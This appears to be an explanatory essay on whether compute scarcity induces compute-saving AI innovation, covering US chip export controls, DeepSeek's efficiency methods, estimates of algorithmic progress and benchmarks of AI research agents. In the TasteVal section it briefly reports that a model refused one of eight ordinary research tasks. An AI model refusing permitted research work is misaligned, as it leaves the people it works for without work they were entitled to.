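In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and tightened the rules in each of the next two years. Chinese labs lost access to chips on a known date, for a reason unrelated to their own research, so the controls offer a test similar to China's rare-earth quotas. In theory, a lab with a fixed amount of search effort should shift more of it to saving compute if σ is below 1. But AI labs everywhere were already finding compute-saving methods, so the test requires an estimate of how fast Chinese labs would have found them without the controls.

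### How fast compute requirements fall

Epoch AI describes two ways to estimate how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls. Researchers can find the models that reached that level with the least compute and track how that amount fell over time, or they can fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and release date. Anson Ho and colleagues took the second approach in 2024 with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli, they estimated that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold fall each year.

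Newer estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the yearly fall at between fourfold and eightfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the first approach on models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16-fold to 60-fold. That range measures how fast cheaper models catch up, so it can include what they learned from the leading models. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful for tracking progress over many years.

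Efficiency gains in running finished models are harder to observe than gains in training them, because a price cut may only reflect a smaller profit margin. *The Price of Progress* (2025) therefore looks at open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies offer to run, and divides the fall in their prices by the fall in hardware prices. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, this gives an efficiency gain of about threefold a year.

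Experiments give lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using each year's published designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

### Savings that grow with the size of the training run

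Model size may explain the gap between the experiments and the other estimates. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested well-known improvements on small models and found that together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for methods they had not tested brought the total to less than 100, whereas Ho's figures imply a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

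They then compared two designs at several sizes. The LSTM, which was standard for language before 2017, reads text one word at a time, while the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, processes a whole passage at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the amounts of compute used for training in 2023 implies a 352-fold saving.

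A second change, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, cut the compute needed at that scale by a further factor of 3.7. All other changes together cut it by a factor of 2.6. The total saving is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and in logarithmic terms the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of it. But the total rests on a very long extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used under 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, while the 2023 budget in the calculation, a trend figure for notable models, is about 10²².

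Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates, using an earlier version of the study, that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations.

A method that saves more compute in larger runs is worth less to a lab with few chips, just as the better tool was worth less to the workshop when workers were scarce. Filtering training data may be worth more to such a lab, since Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped small training runs but harmed very large ones.

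### What DeepSeek saved

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 US export rules. It calculates as fast as the H100, the chip it replaced in China, but exchanges data with other chips at less than half the speed. The United States restricted the H800 in October 2023.

DeepSeek's technical reports describe three main ways of saving compute. The first is a "mixture of experts", a network split into many small parts, only a few of which process each token (a word or part of a word). V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it does about one-eighteenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary network of the same size. An ordinary network of that size would be more capable, so the saving is smaller when comparing networks of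 equal capability.

The second saving is in memory. As a language model processes text, it stores data about every earlier token, which it uses in a process called attention to relate each new token to the earlier ones. DeepSeek compressed this data to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. A document of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up about 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

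Third, DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take up half the space, and the chips can multiply them up to twice as fast. In tests on smaller models, the loss of precision changed the training error by less than 0.25 per cent.

The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's model, which V3 matched or beat on most benchmarks. DeepSeek's inventions account for only part of this elevenfold difference, because V3 came out five months later and Meta had deliberately chosen a simpler design that was easier to train. The often-quoted cost of under $6 million for V3 assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour and covers only the final run, not the experiments before it.

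### Did scarcity produce these methods?

Most of the ideas were older than the shortage or came from companies with plenty of chips.

| Method | Earlier work elsewhere | DeepSeek's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Google, 2017 | More and smaller experts |
| Storing less attention data | Google, 2019 and 2023 | A new way to compress it |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Nvidia, Arm and Intel, 2022 | Early use in a very large model |
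| Learning to predict several tokens at once | Meta, 2024 | An adapted version |

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced the origins of 17 innovations in DeepSeek's V3 model and found that DeepSeek had developed five of them. The true share may be lower, since companies tend to cite their own work.

The best case for induced innovation is DeepSeek's work on communication between chips, a less famous part of V3. The export rules had slowed the links between chips but not the chips themselves. To work around the slow links, DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip to manage communication. The form of a rule had also affected what engineers improved in American power companies' scrubbers. V3's mixture-of-experts design cannot be a response to slow links, because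 it makes chips exchange more data, but it could be a response to having few chips or little money.

Companies with plenty of chips have since adopted similar designs. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time. As Salter would have expected, all companies want cheaper ways to train models. Scarcity may have made DeepSeek search harder for savings, but many of the methods it used would have been worth adopting without export controls.

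Chinese labs have continued in the same direction. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion for each token, fewer than V3 does. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model when Moonshot announced it in July 2026. Other labs have replaced the scarce imported chips. *The Institutional Scaling Law* (2026) reports that Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese-made Huawei chips.

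### Stockpiles, rented chips and rivals' outputs

DeepSeek also had more chips than its models' reputation suggests. High-Flyer, the investment fund behind it, bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls began, and DeepSeek's H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including versions made for China.

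Other companies got round the rules in several ways. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, found Chinese companies using restricted chips. They also describe how Tencent ran its Hunyuan-Large model on the H20, a much slower chip that the rules then allowed, with software that made better use of it. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, put the best controlled chip at 23.6 times the performance of the best uncontrolled one, before a rule change reduced the ratio to 3.54. Stockpiles, smuggling and renting made the actual shortage smaller than one would expect from these ratios alone.

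A lab can also save compute through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of an earlier model's ability for 3 per cent of the training compute. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has said that its web data contained some text by OpenAI's models but that it did not collect this text on purpose. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The companies' published methods are real, but nobody outside them knows how much of their models' ability came from distillation. To the extent that it did, the companies relied on compute that others had already paid for.

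Differences in the labs' budgets also complicate the test. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Some of that difference comes from the export controls, but smaller companies would have bought fewer chips and had reason to economise even without them.

### Research before and after the controls

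A better test would compare many researchers over time. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It finds that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted, relative to other countries', towards compressing models, running them with less compute and adapting them with little extra training, which is the direction Hicks would have predicted.

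They also counted how often programmers copied open language-model projects to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. These counts measure adoption, since the programmers were copying existing software.

Jin and colleagues describe these patterns as associations, and the release of ChatGPT makes it hard to attribute them to the export controls. OpenAI released it less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and researchers everywhere changed what they worked on. Comparing China with other countries removes the part of that change they shared, but not the effects particular to China, where labs had less money and people could not officially use ChatGPT. American labs were also buying as many chips as they could get, so both groups in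 the comparison wanted more compute.

Patents do not show a clear shift towards saving compute. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) covers patents granted up to 2023 and finds that the two countries' mixes of AI subfields had become more alike. But an invention's subfield does not indicate which input it saves, and few inventions made after October 2022 would have become granted patents by then. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technologies affected by American restrictions with unaffected ones. In the affected fields, American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent, and Chinese companies applied for fewer patents abroad. The study suggests that losing access to the American market gave Chinese companies less reason to innovate. If so, the market-size effect in Acemoglu's model worked against any effect of scarcity.

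### The compute behind past innovations

Scarcity cannot lead to new methods if finding them takes more chips than a lab has. Barnett estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. One H100 could repeat them in roughly a day. A quarter of the innovations took hardly any computation to develop, but some of these needed many chips for a short time, for example to test ways of splitting a model between machines.

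About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible on eight H100s, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. But among innovations that needed a significant amount of arithmetic, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If requirements keep rising at past rates, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

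These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, which may have used far more compute than the published experiments. They also come from years when leading labs had plenty of chips and little reason to save compute, so researchers could probably have managed with less. Barnett expects that under a strict cap they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for different kinds of innovation. He is predicting induced innovation, but the prediction can't be tested with his data.

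He also counts every innovation equally, although Gundlach and colleagues found that a few changes produced most of the gains. Those gains may look modest in small experiments. The Transformer is consistent with both findings, since its inventors needed only eight chips to find it, but most of its benefit appeared in much larger models. A cap could therefore leave many discoveries possible while making the most valuable ones harder to recognise and less useful.

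If Barnett is right about current requirements, a lab with thousands of chips can still test most new ideas. It runs short of chips when it trains its largest models and serves customers. DeepSeek's best-known methods save compute and memory in these two tasks.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and several groups track how far they trail the best closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a closed model first reached the same score. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, on 3 December 2026.

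| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Chinese models, general ability, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The other three figures come from two Epoch AI sources, *Open-weight models* and a comparison of American and Chinese models. In the comparison, the lag has varied from four to 14 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months for two other Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

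*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, as Raschka notes, so the true gap between labs could be larger.

A short lag shows that the controls have not kept Chinese labs far from the frontier, but it is much weaker evidence of how they stayed close. For a lab that arrives 93 days late, general progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.3 if requirements fall threefold a year, or 1.8 if they fall tenfold. If a Chinese lab matched a rival's model with a tenth of the training compute, the rest of the saving would have to come from other sources, such as its own methods, distillation or waste at the rival. Nobody has published the compute figures needed to work this out for the 2026 models.

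The lag also can't be compared with what it would have been without export controls. With more chips, Chinese labs might have taken the lead or been just as far behind. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, yet Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the frontier, so access to chips is clearly not the only cause of the gap.

Benchmarks also don't measure whether a lab has enough computing capacity to serve its customers. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. The company still planned to release the weights, which would let other organisations run the model on their own chips.

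## Experiments on AI systems that do research with limited compute

Chinese and American labs differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of scarce chips. Experiments on AI systems can hold more constant, because the experimenter can give every system the same problem, chip and number of hours. The existing experiments test how well AI systems can learn more from each experiment they run, by choosing experiments well and reading the results correctly, and how well they can invent methods that make models need less compute to train or run.

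### How TasteVal measures efficiency

*TasteVal*, which Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn published in October 2026, measures how well AI systems choose experiments. It has eight open-ended tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The system being tested describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The tested system's programming skill therefore has little effect on the comparison. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of real time.

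Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best expert attempt at each task is the baseline. Each AI system made six attempts per task.

If the best expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and a model passes that score after 20, the model is twice as efficient as the expert. If the model instead finishes with a score that the expert had reached after 10 hours, it is a quarter as efficient. Jaffe and Sherburn average these ratios over all attempts and tasks.

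Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, measured from a weak starting solution, have doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Opus 5.5's final scores were only 1.14 times as good as the best experts'. Improvements come slowly late in an attempt, so a small lead in score can correspond to a large saving in compute.

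The figure of 2.3 is also an indirect estimate. Once a model passes the experts' best score, comparing it with them shows only how quickly it reached that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and converted the result to the experts' scale. The conversion factors vary up to ninefold between tasks. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, though leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed its result.

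### Using thought to save experiments

Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt, while the best experts proposed 49. It may still have trained as many models, because AI systems sometimes put several training runs into one experiment. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. But another Claude model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation, and rarely stopped an unpromising one early.

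A researcher who can predict a result does not need to run the experiment. *TasteVal* tests how well models can predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments, given a description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones. The best models' error is about halfway between the error from guessing that the score will not change and the error that chance variation makes unavoidable.

More thinking also seems to save compute. Opus 5.0 was 0.58 times as efficient as the best experts at its lowest thinking setting and 1.29 times as efficient at its highest. Making it think much longer still multiplied its efficiency by an estimated further 1.38, though this gain could be due to chance. In that version, the model often predicted numerical results in advance and set conditions for stopping an experiment, and it read more widely. Of these tests, this one comes closest to showing that cognitive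 labour shifts towards saving compute when labour becomes more plentiful. But the software forced the model to keep thinking between experiments, and the habits it adopted are standard research practice, so this was not invention.

The efficiency measure leaves out the chips that run the AI researcher. An average Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282, about $100 of it for the H100. Most of the rest went to running AI models, including the coding agent. A lab short of chips for every purpose would have to count the chips that run those models as well.

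The tasks are also easier to score than much of AI research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Because each researcher has one chip, the results concern how long a series of experiments takes, and may not apply to a lab that runs thousands of experiments at once, many of them much larger.

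### Savings from AlphaEvolve and training contests

*TasteVal* also used an AI system to check 540 of the models' final submissions for ideas that were new relative to published research. It found none. The experts' submissions had none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something new. Evidence of invention has to come from longer projects that aim at it.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) is a system that improves computer code. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Google has used it to write a rule for assigning work to machines in its data centres and to speed up the code that trains its Gemini models. An update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), adds results from other companies, including the payments firm Klarna.

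Another test is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance on eight H100s as fast as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, traced how the record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 86 seconds in March 2026. AI agents shared credit with people for four of the 77 records, and METR classified none of the four as involving a deep new idea. In a later test, METR (2026) gave agents 32 H100s and up to $10,000 each to beat the March record.

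The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a similar project on his own small model. According to Fortune (2026), his agent did 700 experiments in two days and found 20 useful changes.

| Method | Saving | Use on larger models |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, data-centre scheduling | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity | Not specific to any model |
| AlphaEvolve, matrix multiplication | 23% faster step, 1% less training time | Used to train Gemini |
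| AlphaEvolve, attention code | Up to 32.5% faster step | No figure for a whole training run |
| AlphaEvolve at Klarna | Training twice as fast | One of Klarna's largest models |
| Karpathy's agent | Training 11% faster | Measured on a larger but still small model |
| Claude Opus 4.8, speedrun | About 1.5% faster | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5, speedrun | About 1% faster | Not tested |

A large improvement to one step can save little overall, as happened with Gemini. If making the step 23 per cent faster cut training time by 1 per cent, the step took up only about 5 per cent of that time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. Klarna's much larger gain may mean that its code had more room for improvement than Google's.

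Savings found on a small model don't always carry over to a large one. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's to come from changes good enough to accept. But he described the agents' work as mostly "fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. Some of the rejected changes worked only because the agents had fitted them to the contest's exact target. People have done better at finding savings that carry over. Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training, began as a speedrun record, and developers later used it in large models such as Kimi K2.

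### Abundant chips and wasteful experiments

The agents in METR's test were good at finding small savings but used a lot of compute to find them. Opus 4.8 spent about $3,300 to make training 1.3 per cent faster, and experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. Two leading human contributors said they had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, or roughly $300 a record. The six records they discussed in detail averaged gains of about 1.6 per cent. By these figures, the agent used around ten times as much experimental compute for the same improvement.

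METR thinks the agents were probably inefficient because they had continuous access to so many chips. In *TasteVal*, where the same model had one chip and a strict limit, it was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts. An agent may therefore use compute more carefully when it has less, which would be ordinary substitution. But the two tests used different tasks and different human comparisons, and neither compared agents that had different numbers of chips.

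One of the human contributors said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". But the contest's training runs last under two minutes, so contributors can test many ideas using little compute, which researchers working on the largest models cannot do.

### Choosing what to work on

Induced innovation is about which problems inventors choose, but in all these tests people had already chosen the problem. AlphaEvolve improves whatever program its users give it. One of its developers told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical pieces of code where a speed-up would have the most impact. Rosenberg similarly described engineers looking for the bottleneck in a factory, but here people found the bottleneck and the AI system worked on it. Google also had more chips than almost any other company, so AlphaEvolve's savings further support Salter's view that firms welcome any cut in cost.

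The speedrun's goal is to save computing time, so it can hardly show whether scarcity would have led agents to pursue that goal. TasteVal's researchers had instructions to get the highest score and to use all 40 hours. Nobody asked them to save compute, but they also could not choose which input to save.

AI systems seem to be weaker at choosing problems than at working on them. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. *IdeaTaste* scores proposals by their resemblance to human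 choices, so a good idea that nobody pursued would score badly. Still, if AI systems choose problems poorly, they may miss a compute-saving project even when it would be worthwhile.

### An experiment with random budgets

Ho and Whitfill, and later Cunningham and colleagues, proposed giving researchers random amounts of compute to see how much progress they make. To test induced innovation, the experimenter would also have to record what the researchers work on.

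Existing data cannot replace such an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated their results as if every attempt had stopped early, and Opus 5.5's efficiency stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for any limit from 10 to 40 hours. But the models had planned for 40 hours and might have chosen different experiments if told they had only 10. METR noticed informally that agents with 32 chips tried slightly more ambitious experiments than agents with eight, which is a hint that the budget affects what they attempt.

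A suitable experiment might give many teams of copies of one AI system a broad goal, such as producing the most capable small model. The experimenter would randomly vary how many chip-hours each team had for experiments and how much thinking it could do. The instructions would state these limits without suggesting that the teams should save compute. Judges who did not know a team's limits would sort its projects into those that save compute, those that save the AI researchers' own effort and those that save neither.

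Experiments need to vary how much thinking teams get, not only how many chips, because a team with fewer chips also has less compute for a new method to improve. Giving some teams more thinking with the same chips would come closer to a future in which AI researchers are plentiful and compute is scarce. Those teams should put a larger share of their inventive effort into saving compute if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, and a smaller share if it is above 1. Comparing the progress of teams with different mixes of thinking and chips would also estimate σ directly.

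The teams would need more than 40 hours of computing, because searching for a new method also uses compute. If a method took 8 hours to find and cut the compute needed for later experiments by 20 per cent, a team with 40 hours would gain nothing from it.

Teams with few chips will also save compute without inventing anything, by running smaller experiments and repeating fewer of them. To isolate the savings from invention, the experimenter could give each team's new methods to fresh teams and measure how much compute the methods save. Testing the methods under both tight and generous compute budgets would separate those that are useful only when compute is scarce from those that are useful even when it is plentiful, a distinction Hicks drew in 1932.

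AI systems make this kind of experiment affordable. Two hundred attempts would cost about $56,000 at *TasteVal*'s average for Opus 5.5, compared with $1.8 million for human experts, though longer attempts would cost more. The results would depend on the goal the system is given, since it earns no profit from its inventions, and on its training, since it may favour compute-saving methods because its training data includes many papers about them. Comparing teams made up of copies of the same system would remove much of that bias, because every team would share it. Where people choose the projects, as they did for AlphaEvolve, the experimenter would have to vary those people's budgets and see which problems they assign.
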